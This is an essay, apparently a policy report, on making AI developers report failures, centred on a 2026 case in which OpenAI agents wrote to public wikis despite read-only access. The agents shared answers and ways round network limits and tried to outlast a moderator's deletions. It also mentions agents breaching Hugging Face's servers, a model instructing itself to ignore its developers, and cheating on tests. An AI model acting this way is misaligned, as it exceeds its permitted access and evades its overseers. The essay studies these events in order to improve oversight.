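That protection did little for South Africa, which reported a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, to the WHO on 24 November 2021. The next day Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries, and the United States and the European Union soon introduced their own restrictions. Dutch scientists later found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. South African scientists warned that the loss of flights was delaying the chemicals they needed to track the variant. A government that saw this could reasonably conclude that it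 should sequence fewer samples.

An AI developer that conceals a failure is probably less likely to be found out than a government that conceals an outbreak. A spreading virus makes people ill in other countries, whose governments can test them, but an AI agent that misbehaves on its developer's own servers may leave no evidence outside them.

### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents found a way to post on the web, although OpenAI had let them only read it. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents what they posted. The company had given the agents timed research tasks, usually with five questions in a row about subjects such as tobacco use in the United States in 1990. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a 43-minute break, and then about a minute for each later question.

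The agents made about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. Nearly all were on DSEWiki, a 25-year-old German wiki for programmers with only 20 edits in the previous decade. Many agents had identical questions, so they could cheat by copying answers others had posted. They also asked each other which question would come next and shared ways to get round their network restrictions. On 19 June, while a moderator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ so that it would last longer.

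Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen discovered the posts in late August without access to OpenAI's systems. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of software an agent might be able to write to under such restrictions. Its suggestions included early wikis. The moderator had deleted many of the pages, but the wiki had saved every edit longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could rebuild most of them. They then removed personal information and published the data for others to check.

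The evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was strong even before the company confirmed it. About half of the agents had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, though anyone could have chosen those names. Some 98.5% of the edits on DSEWiki came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. Stronger evidence came from a tool that OpenAI's models use to fetch web pages, which usually requested the edited page within minutes of an edit. The researchers could not see the agents' internal reasoning and did not know whether the tasks were for training or testing.

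Some of the dates come from Willison and from noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*.

| Date, 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents first write to DSEWiki | Edit history |
| 2 June | A moderator begins deleting their posts | Edit history |
| 16–22 June | Agents make about 13,000 edits | Edit history |
| 21 June | Visits begin from addresses registered to OpenAI's offices | Visitor logs |
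| 22 June | The edits stop, apart from a few on 1 and 2 July | Edit history |
| 26 June | 33 addresses that the researchers attribute to OpenAI employees visit | Visitor logs |
| 9 July | Other OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI's account |
| 26 August | OpenAI's report on Hugging Face leaves out the wiki | The report itself |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish | Public |
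| 5 September | OpenAI confirms the episode | Public statement |

The researchers infer that OpenAI employees saw the posts in June and stopped the agents. The timing makes this very likely, but the logs don't show who gave an order or whether senior managers found out.

Accounts of what happened inside OpenAI afterwards come from anonymous sources. Two people familiar with the matter told the Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter that officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some investigators had wanted to look more widely at this kind of activity but met resistance from others inside the company, including legal advisers. Nolan describes Reuters' sources as employees whom executives had pressed to keep quiet, but Seetharaman and Satter don't call them employees or report that pressure.

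OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. A spokesperson also said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach. The reported denial did not address when officials had learned of the wiki.

In a statement on 5 September, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) largely as a research question to cover in publications, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It said it had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because it affected both companies' security. OpenAI added that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI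 behaviour* (2026).

Other investigators soon found more sites the agents had used, as Axios also reported. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed findings from six groups or individuals, who all counted more than ten additional sites. Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify every site, and described the behaviour as closer to spam than hacking. DSEWiki's operator still spent hours cleaning up. Helmut Leitner, who hosts that wiki and five others the agents used, said OpenAI had not contacted him.

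### Did the silence need a motive?

Unclear definitions and slow procedures could explain the silence in June and early July. The Hugging Face attack had not yet happened, so OpenAI could not have been protecting itself from its consequences. The people who stopped the agents may have seen just another case of models cheating. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) points out that OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets reporting deadlines, but that an old wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit any of the code's categories.

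OpenAI was also slow to publish less embarrassing cases. In ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admits that it often waited to collect several instances in one report. The oldest of the six cases it published on 16 September was from October 2025, about 11 months earlier, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months late. The volume of material may partly explain the delays. Mowshowitz cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together examining tens of thousands of possible incidents. But a shared incentive to stay quiet would also make several companies slow, so their delays do not rule out that motive.

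By August the innocent explanation is weaker. Casar had asked about models acting outside their authorised limits, a description that fits the wiki episode whether or not it counts as a security incident. OpenAI's reply of 31 August mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, but did not describe or count them. The footnote may have referred to something else, since agents had also breached OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the reply a cover-up, which would be true only if the people who approved it knew about the wiki and deliberately left it out. Reuters' sources make this plausible, but no public document proves it.

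Willison finds a cover-up hard to believe because the evidence was already public on dozens of websites. Whether concealment made sense depends on how likely discovery seemed at the time. If outsiders had an independent 5% chance of noticing the agents on each site, the chance of exposure would be 5% with one site and 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%, with all 24. At 5%, silence would be the better choice given the losses assumed earlier. An official who knew only about DSEWiki could therefore have thought silence was safe when exposure was actually likely.

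Nolan reports that on 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived. If it arrived before 4 September, OpenAI had considered the episode serious enough to report to a regulator while keeping it from the public. If it arrived later, the publicity may have prompted OpenAI to send it.

Von Arx has said she doubts the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki episode. This is possible, but OpenAI already knew about the wiki and still ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Disclosure would have helped only if outsiders had pressed the company to change its tests or Hugging Face had strengthened its defences in the 18 days between the first visits from OpenAI's offices and the attack.

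Different reasons for silence need different remedies. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out what the company will disclose, which should help when staff are unsure whether an event qualifies. It would do much less to prevent a decision to withhold an event that everyone involved recognised as embarrassing.

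## How reporting can be made worth doing

A company has reason to stay silent when reporting would harm it more than the risk of exposure. Governments can make reporting less harmful to the company, make the consequences of silence worse or make exposure more likely. Civil aviation has worked for fifty years to make reporting less harmful to those who do it.

### How aviation protects people who report

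On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. The United pilots told their company, but there was no way to share the information with other airlines (NASA, 2021).

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in April 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more freely to an organisation with no power to punish them, and NASA agreed to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened a year later. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how it works:

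1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else tells NASA about an actual or potential safety problem.
2. NASA screens the report. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still on it.
3. NASA date-stamps the strip that identifies the reporter and sends it back as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. Analysts delete any other details that could identify people. NASA sends urgent warnings to the FAA and publishes its findings.
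5. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, the reporter can use the strip as proof of having reported. The FAA may still record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension.

The immunity applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The reporter must also have had no violation on record in the previous five years and have sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of the date when they should have known about it. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports and says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

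Reporting a mistake to NASA doesn't raise a pilot's chance of punishment. If the FAA had a 2% chance of finding out about the mistake, and a suspension would cost the pilot $10,000 in pay, a report that protected the pilot from suspension would be worth $200 on average and take perhaps half an hour to write. But disclosing an AI failure can raise a company's chance of punishment, because the regulator often finds out from the company's report.

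ASRS receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which shows that people are willing to use it. The number can't be used to calculate an accident risk or even an error rate, because reporting is voluntary and pilots have most reason to report the mistakes that the FAA might punish. NASA also can't ask reporters new questions once it has returned their identification strips. The system is good at finding hazards, such as a confusing instruction at one airport, but poor at measuring how common they are.

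The European Union combines protection with a duty to report in aviation. Under Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, aviation staff must report many kinds of safety occurrence, normally within 72 hours. The regulation defines a "just culture" as one that does not punish people for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report. Subject to national criminal law, governments may not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they learned of only from a report. The protection does not apply to someone who showed a severe disregard of an obvious risk.

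Evidence from Denmark suggests that protecting people who report can increase reporting. After a 2001 law made reports confidential and free of penalty, reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The same law also made it an offence not to report, so the protection may not explain the whole increase.

### A safe harbour for AI developers

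A safe harbour is a legal promise not to use a good-faith report against the reporter, or to reduce the penalty. In the earlier example, reporting cost a company 10 and became worthwhile once the chance of exposure reached 25%. If 4 of that 10 was the expected fine, waiving it would lower the cut-off to 15%. The company would still face lawsuits, delays and bad publicity.

AI companies could report to a body with no power to fine them, just as pilots report to NASA. But removing names would protect the companies much less than it protects pilots, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers. A report of 1,200 agents sharing a message board, for example, would be easy to trace to OpenAI.

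ASRS also protects individuals, whereas a company usually decides whether to report an AI failure. The FAA's separate scheme for airlines and other companies is a closer model. Under that scheme, the FAA normally waives the fine if a company reports an inadvertent violation before the agency discovers it, stops it at once and makes a lasting fix that the agency accepts.

The Trump administration has begun to consider legal protection, but accounts differ on who would benefit. The White House's AI task force met on 12 November 2026. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays a Bloomberg report that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, so that AI companies would report serious ones. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes options for banks,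 energy companies and other providers of critical infrastructure. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* also describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. It quotes the task force on organisations that until recently "had reasonable protections in place", a description that fits victims much better than developers. If the relief is only for victims, a power company could report an attack by a rogue agent with less legal risk, but the agent's developer would have no new reason to report it.

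The main objection to a safe harbour is that it could shield negligence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the legal scholar Ryan Calo says that negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. A broad shield could weaken that pressure. For example, an Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in April would protect developers from liability for catastrophic harm unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly, provided that they had published safety and transparency reports, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). A company that was negligent but not reckless would therefore be protected if it had published these general documents, even if it never reported the failure.

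A narrower safe harbour can avoid most of this problem by waiving the fine but still letting victims sue. Suppose a precaution costs a developer 5 and cuts the chance of an incident from 20% to 10%. An incident brings a fine of 20 and damages of 60.

| What the developer still has to pay | Average saving from the precaution | Worth its cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine and damages | 8 | Yes |
| Damages only | 6 | Yes |
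| Neither | 0 | No |

The law could also bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence while letting them prove the same facts from logs or witnesses. Similarly, the FAA can't use an ASRS report but can act on what it learns elsewhere.

A safe harbour for companies that report incidents can exclude gross negligence, as the EU's aviation rule does. That exclusion is harder to apply to a company than to a pilot who misheard an altitude. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that OpenAI ran the test that led to the Hugging Face breach with insufficient safeguards. Only an investigation could establish whether that was an honest misjudgement or disregard of an obvious risk. Protection should therefore be provisional when a report arrives and lapse if investigators find gross negligence or deliberate omissions. Companies would get less certainty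 than they want, but unconditional protection would be too generous to a developer that had neglected containment.

### How heavy fines can bury useful reports

A government could instead fine companies that fail to report. For decades, banks have faced such fines if they fail to report transactions that look like money laundering. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) shows how fines can make those reports less useful.

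In Takáts's model, a bank pays to check a transaction and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is criminal. It can file a report but can't convey everything it knows. If it doesn't report a transaction that prosecutors later prove to be money laundering, the government fines it. There is no fine for reporting an innocent customer. The bank will therefore report even a transaction that looks innocent whenever

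chance it is criminal × chance of discovery × fine > cost of reporting

The same model can describe an AI developer. Suppose the developer has 10,000 unusual events a year, of which 100 are serious. Checking an event costs $100 and correctly shows whether it is serious 90% of the time. Filing a report costs $1,000. Regulators discover a fifth of the serious events that the developer doesn't report.

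| Fine per missed event | Developer's cheapest choice | Reports | Share that are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $116,000 | Check nothing and report nothing | 0 | None |
| $116,000 to $4.46 million | Report events that look serious | 1,080 | 8.3% |
| Over $4.46 million | Report everything | 10,000 | 1% |

The highest fines lead to reports of the last 10 serious events, along with 8,910 harmless ones. The receiver then knows no more about any given event than it would from the overall average.

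Better detection calls for smaller fines. If regulators discovered 80% of unreported serious events instead of 20%, both limits in the table would fall by three-quarters. If an AI model could write each report for $10, no fine would produce selective reporting. It would take a fine of about $56,000 to make checking worthwhile for the developer, but at anything above about $45,000 it would also report events that looked harmless. Where reports are cheap, Takáts proposes charging a fee for each one, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. Requiring a senior engineer to justify and sign every report would have a similar effect.

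The American data fit the theory loosely. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The US agency that receives the reports complained of "defensive filing" by banks that reported transactions regardless of how suspicious they were.

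That complaint is better evidence than the prosecution figures, which also depend on prosecutors' priorities. The agency didn't start fining banks for neglecting reports until 2002, three years after prosecutions peaked, although other authorities' penalties had been rising earlier.

Experience in Europe suggests that enforcement need not lead to a flood of useless reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks that were not. Inspections led banks to file more reports, including more high-quality ones, mainly when the authorities followed up, even with just a letter of reprimand. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that Dutch banks filed fewer but better reports after a policy change, while in most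 countries reports increased and became less informative. They attribute the difference to legal institutions and culture.

These findings are compatible with Takáts's model, in which moderate pressure improves reporting and only excessive pressure makes it worse. They favour inspections and modest fines over a very large fine for every missed event. A government could reserve severe penalties for companies that knowingly conceal a failure, so that no company has to report a doubtful event just to be safe. But this would give companies a reason to avoid finding out about failures, so the government should also require them to monitor their models and keep logs.

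### The White House's demand

In early October 2026, the White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly. Shorouk News says the warning mentioned consequences but did not define them. Anthropic's disclosure of its models' visa applications isn't evidence that the demand worked, because by Hoefer's account Anthropic had already made it when the demand came.

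Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Emil Michael, the defence official in charge of designing the reporting process, told the meeting on 12 November about progress on national standards. The task force has 120 days from 4 October, or until about 1 February 2027, to make its recommendations.

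No finished process or penalty for late reports appears to have followed by early December. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on 30 November that companies still decided how, when and what to report. The Justice Department announced a body to coordinate AI enforcement on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists six tasks for it, none of which concerns late or missing incident reports.

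A vague threat is a poor way to get good reports, because a cautious company may report everything while a bolder one may report little and bet that it won't be punished. The switch within a month from threatening consequences to recommending leniency will not have helped companies decide which approach is wiser.

### OpenAI's voluntary framework

OpenAI's disclosure rules, adopted after the wiki episode, allow any employee to flag a suspected case of misalignment. Safety and alignment staff investigate the case and decide whether to publish it. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that an employee who disagrees with a decision to withhold a case can take it to senior leadership.

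Investigators put each case on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs little further investigation, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. The third track, for complex cases and especially those that involve third parties, has no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI may issue an early notice while it investigates, but legal, security and disclosure obligations can delay the details.

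The deadlines are therefore firmest for the cases where they matter least. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track. The wiki episode probably would have too, since it affected somebody else's website. There are good reasons to take longer over these cases, such as giving a victim time to close a security hole. But a short first notice could still have a fixed deadline, even if it left out the victim's name.

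The framework still removes some excuses for not reporting. Employees know where to send a case, and a flag creates a record that managers would have to explain if the case came out later. Regular publication may also make each report less damaging, because readers come to expect reports. But OpenAI judges its own cases, and an appeal to senior leadership might not have overcome the internal resistance that some investigators reportedly met over the summer.

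OpenAI published six reports with the framework and warned, according to ITPro, that they should not be "considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". One report describes an unreleased model that wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 summaries containing such instructions, but calculating a rate also requires the number of summaries it searched. The framework could become much more useful to a warning system if each report included the number of records searched.

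There is no obvious sign of a second batch, so it is too early to judge whether OpenAI meets its targets. Other developers have been slow to disclose incidents too, and CNA notes that companies sometimes came forward only after independent researchers had found the evidence. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants to develop a common standard with other developers, researchers and regulators. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an AI law research group, thinks voluntary reports are not enough and wants mandatory reporting backed by powers to investigate.

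### Employees who speak out

Companies also have more reason to report a failure when it is likely to come out anyway, and employees are often the first people who could disclose it. Suppose 20 employees know about a failure and each has a 1% chance of telling a regulator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 18%. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 3%, that figure would rise to about 46%. In practice, colleagues influence each other, and a company might respond to the protection by telling fewer people. If only five employees knew, the chance at 3% each would fall to about 14%.

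Existing protections are narrow. California's SB 53 protects only employees responsible for managing critical safety risks from retaliation, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. An engineer on another team who noticed agents filling up a wiki and reported it would probably not be protected, because the engineer doesn't have that responsibility and the incident is neither kind of problem. Tam's *United States* reports that Connecticut has also adopted whistleblower protections, along with rules on internal reporting of risks.

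Some AI developers support whistleblower protections in principle. OpenAI called for them in June, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, and Anthropic has included them in a draft federal bill. To support a warning system, the law should protect any worker or contractor who reports an incident to a designated office, even if nobody has been hurt yet. The office would have to check these reports, because the people making them may misunderstand an event or have a grievance.

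### Outsiders inside the company

Embedded evaluators can look for failures that no employee has chosen to report. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four organisations, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

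| Who looks | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
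| Researchers using public traces | Only what agents leave on the open web | No company's permission needed |

METR seems to have the stronger position at Anthropic, because it has broad access and the company can't block its conclusions. More organisations are looking at OpenAI, so less depends on any one group's judgement, but an agreed scope could leave out the activity that turns out to matter. Both arrangements clearly improve on the summer's investigation of OpenAI, when three outsiders had six days.

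Bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't send them away, but METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. METR is also part of both companies' arrangements, so a falling-out with it could weaken oversight at two leading developers. A legal right of access would help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that legislation should require embedded evaluators, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

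An evaluator with a right to publish but no duty to report might spend months writing a careful paper about a fault while other companies remained exposed to it. Anthropic's draft bill, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would partly address this by requiring evaluators to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours about any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill. That would cover an emergency but perhaps not a revealing near miss.

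Auditors can check whether a company's reporting works as a whole. Leading developers have told the White House that they will hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) says an independent committee should meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with their accord. Auditors whom companies choose and pay have a reason to be lenient. California is trying to address this with a state registry that sets independence standards for AI auditors and a separate framework for organisations that verify model safety, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An annual audit is too slow to warn anyone about a particular event, but an auditor who samples logs can estimate how many events the company missed or withheld.

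### Researchers and victims

People outside a company often find its failures first but may not know where to report them. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose a standard report that includes the system's identity, the time, the policies the flaw violates and instructions for reproducing it. For a harmful output, the report should also show how often the model produces it in response to relevant prompts, which is much more useful than a screenshot of one bad answer.

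Longpre and Appel want companies to promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules. Terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, so a researcher could break them just by testing a model properly. Cash rewards would give people another reason to report. Many existing reward schemes cover only security flaws, but Longpre and Appel would extend them to safety problems.

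A proposed coordination centre would send each report to every company that might have the same flaw, and later to the public. This would help because a developer gains little by warning its rivals, and a researcher who tells only one company may leave several others exposed. The centre would need staff to check submissions, since rewards can attract as many weak reports as fines do. It would also have to keep dangerous flaws confidential while companies fixed them.

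Victims need a way to report incidents that doesn't depend on the developer. Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should also cover businesses that deploy open-weight models, because the models' developers often can't observe incidents. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one machine to another. If someone released such a worm, its victims might be the only people able to report it. Matias and Zhang also say that New York's RAISE Act gives some parties reasons to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong conflict-of-interest standards.

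Victims should have a right to report an incident without proving which model was responsible and without the developer's permission. The form could include space for whatever evidence they have, such as server logs or text an agent left behind, and investigators could then identify the model.

### Which remedies fit which events

No single remedy covers every kind of failure, because different people know about each kind and they have different reasons to keep quiet.

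| Event | Suitable combination |
|---|---|
| A developer's controls block a dangerous action | Regular confidential summaries to a body that can't impose fines, with auditors sampling the logs |
| An agent reaches somebody else's system | A legal duty with a short deadline, modest fines for late reports and a waiver for prompt ones, and a right for the victim to report and to sue |
| A company knows of a serious failure and hides it | Whistleblower protection, embedded evaluators and severe penalties for proven concealment |
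| A researcher finds a flaw in a released model | A standard report, legal protection for the research and a centre that alerts every affected company |
| An open-weight model causes harm | Reports from victims, hosting companies and businesses that run the model, with some liability relief for victims |

Governments should start with cases where an agent reaches somebody else's system. These cases are easier to define than near misses, and rare enough for a small office to read every report. Victims can also act as a check on the developer by reporting the cases themselves. If they noticed and reported even half of them, the chance of exposure would be at least 50%, twice the level at which developers stopped gaining from silence in the earlier example.

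## How the data can be gamed or falsified

Rewards and penalties that bring in more reports also give people reasons to distort them. Gaming, in the strict sense, means changing what an indicator shows without changing the risk it is meant to measure, and it can be done without making false statements. Other distortions involve false statements, or so much material that the truth is hard to find. It helps to distinguish these methods because a defence against one often doesn't work against another.

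### Improving the score and not the safety

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it to control events. People usually quote a looser version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The original is more precise because it identifies the pattern as what collapses. For a benchmark, that pattern is the link between the score and the danger it stood for. The link breaks because people look for the easiest way to change the score, and it can break even if the benchmark still measures the same thing.

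Suppose a developer could halve its model's rate of cheating on a public test either by teaching the model not to cheat, for $10 million, or by training it on tasks resembling the test, for $1 million. While nobody pays attention to the test, a low rate is decent evidence of honest behaviour elsewhere. Once customers use the test to choose models, the developer has more reason to use the cheaper method, so a low rate becomes weaker evidence. The evidence is also weaker if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even if nobody at the company intended this.

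A developer can also improve its published score without any training, by testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best result. Because scores vary by chance, the best result from ten equally good variants will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their common average. For example, if every variant really cheats 5% of the time and the developer runs each one 1,000 times, the best of the ten will show a rate of about 4%. The first few extra variants bring most of the gain, since two give an advantage of 0.56 standard deviations and 50 give 2.25.

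*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found selective reporting of scores on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Users of the site ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the votes are turned into a score for each model. Some developers tested many variants privately and published only the score of the one they released. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

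To measure how much chance affects scores, researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models landed between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. But a developer that could discard the lower score would gain about 6 points on average without improving its model.

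Arena disputes how much a developer gains by testing many variants. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena says the result depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

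Arena seems to be right about the luck. However, Willison complained that its first response didn't address developers hiding their other scores, which are very important for a warning system. If 26 variants fail a safety test and the 27th passes, the failures suggest that a small change to the model could bring the danger back, but a reader who sees only the pass wouldn't know this.

The problems with Meta's Llama 4 benchmark results went beyond Arena. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the published results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

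Variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so they offer fewer independent chances of a lucky score. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 variants require about the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. They also examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on another leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead lacked statistical support, even assuming nobody had hidden any variants.

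Luck inflates the top score on a benchmark even when everyone reports honestly. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the leading score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was about 0.9 points too high. Of the 13 new records set on that benchmark in 2025, 7 beat the previous record by less than 0.9 points. Anyone who treats new records as early warnings should therefore expect some to be noise.

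The simplest defence is to test the chosen variant again on new tasks. In the earlier example, the lucky variant's cheating rate would return to about 5%. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those from private tests, and limiting how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a developer can sometimes benefit from submitting copies openly, and proposes that each developer rank its own models in advance. If the votes put them in a different order, all the models concerned receive the lowest of their scores, so a lucky copy gains almost nothing.

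### Keeping an event below the threshold

A reporting threshold gives companies a reason to describe an event as slightly less serious than it was. Suppose a law required reports of AI failures that cost at least $1 million. A company that lost $1.03 million could leave some staff time out of its estimate, arrive at $980,000 and report nothing.

If many companies do this, the figures show bunching, an unnatural pile of cases just below the line. To look for it, a statistician sorts events into narrow bands, fits a smooth curve to the bands away from the threshold, and compares the curve with the counts beside it. In this invented example, the recorded losses look suspicious:

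| Loss | Events expected from the curve | Events recorded |
|---|---|---|
| $0.8–0.9 million | 45 | 44 |
| $0.9–1.0 million | 40 | 62 |
| $1.0–1.1 million | 36 | 14 |
| $1.1–1.2 million | 33 | 34 |

A count of 40 typically varies by about 6 by chance, so an excess of 22 is hard to explain by chance, especially when the next band has 22 fewer events than expected.

In the 2000s, officials in Chinese cities got credit for "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index was no higher than 100. The economists Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang tested cities' daily figures for 2001 to 2010 and found a suspicious break at the cut-off in about half of the cities.

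Bunching just below a reporting threshold is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove dishonesty. A company that shuts down a faulty agent quickly to keep its losses under $1 million has done what the law was meant to encourage. Bunching can also occur because people tend to estimate in round numbers. Testing for it requires many events on both sides of the threshold, but most reporting laws cover only those above it. California's thresholds for a catastrophe are so high that there should never be enough events to plot a distribution.

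Many definitions of a reportable AI incident use words such as "significant" rather than a number, so auditors cannot look for cases bunched just below a threshold. They could instead take a random sample of events that a company did not report, remove the company's label, and see whether outside reviewers would classify them the same way. Reporting requirements that increase gradually with the size of the loss also help. If a loss of $980,000 required a short report and one of $1.03 million a slightly longer one, a company would gain little by understating the loss.

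Insiders have reason to play events down, but outsiders often exaggerate them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, writes that it is basically unheard of for a security researcher to understate a flaw in curl, a free program for transferring data. A developer's account and a victim's are therefore likely to err in opposite directions, so it makes sense to collect both.

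### Pressure on the people who compile the figures

From 2003 to 2019, the World Bank published *Doing Business*, an annual report that ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments cared about their rank, and the Bank also sold some of them advice on the conditions the report measured.

Paul Romer, then the World Bank's chief economist, made accusations in January 2018 about the treatment of Chile's numbers and resigned 12 days later. According to the Center for Global Development, the issue then went away until a whistleblower on the team came forward in 2020. The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), gives an unusually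 detailed account of how people change a published figure.

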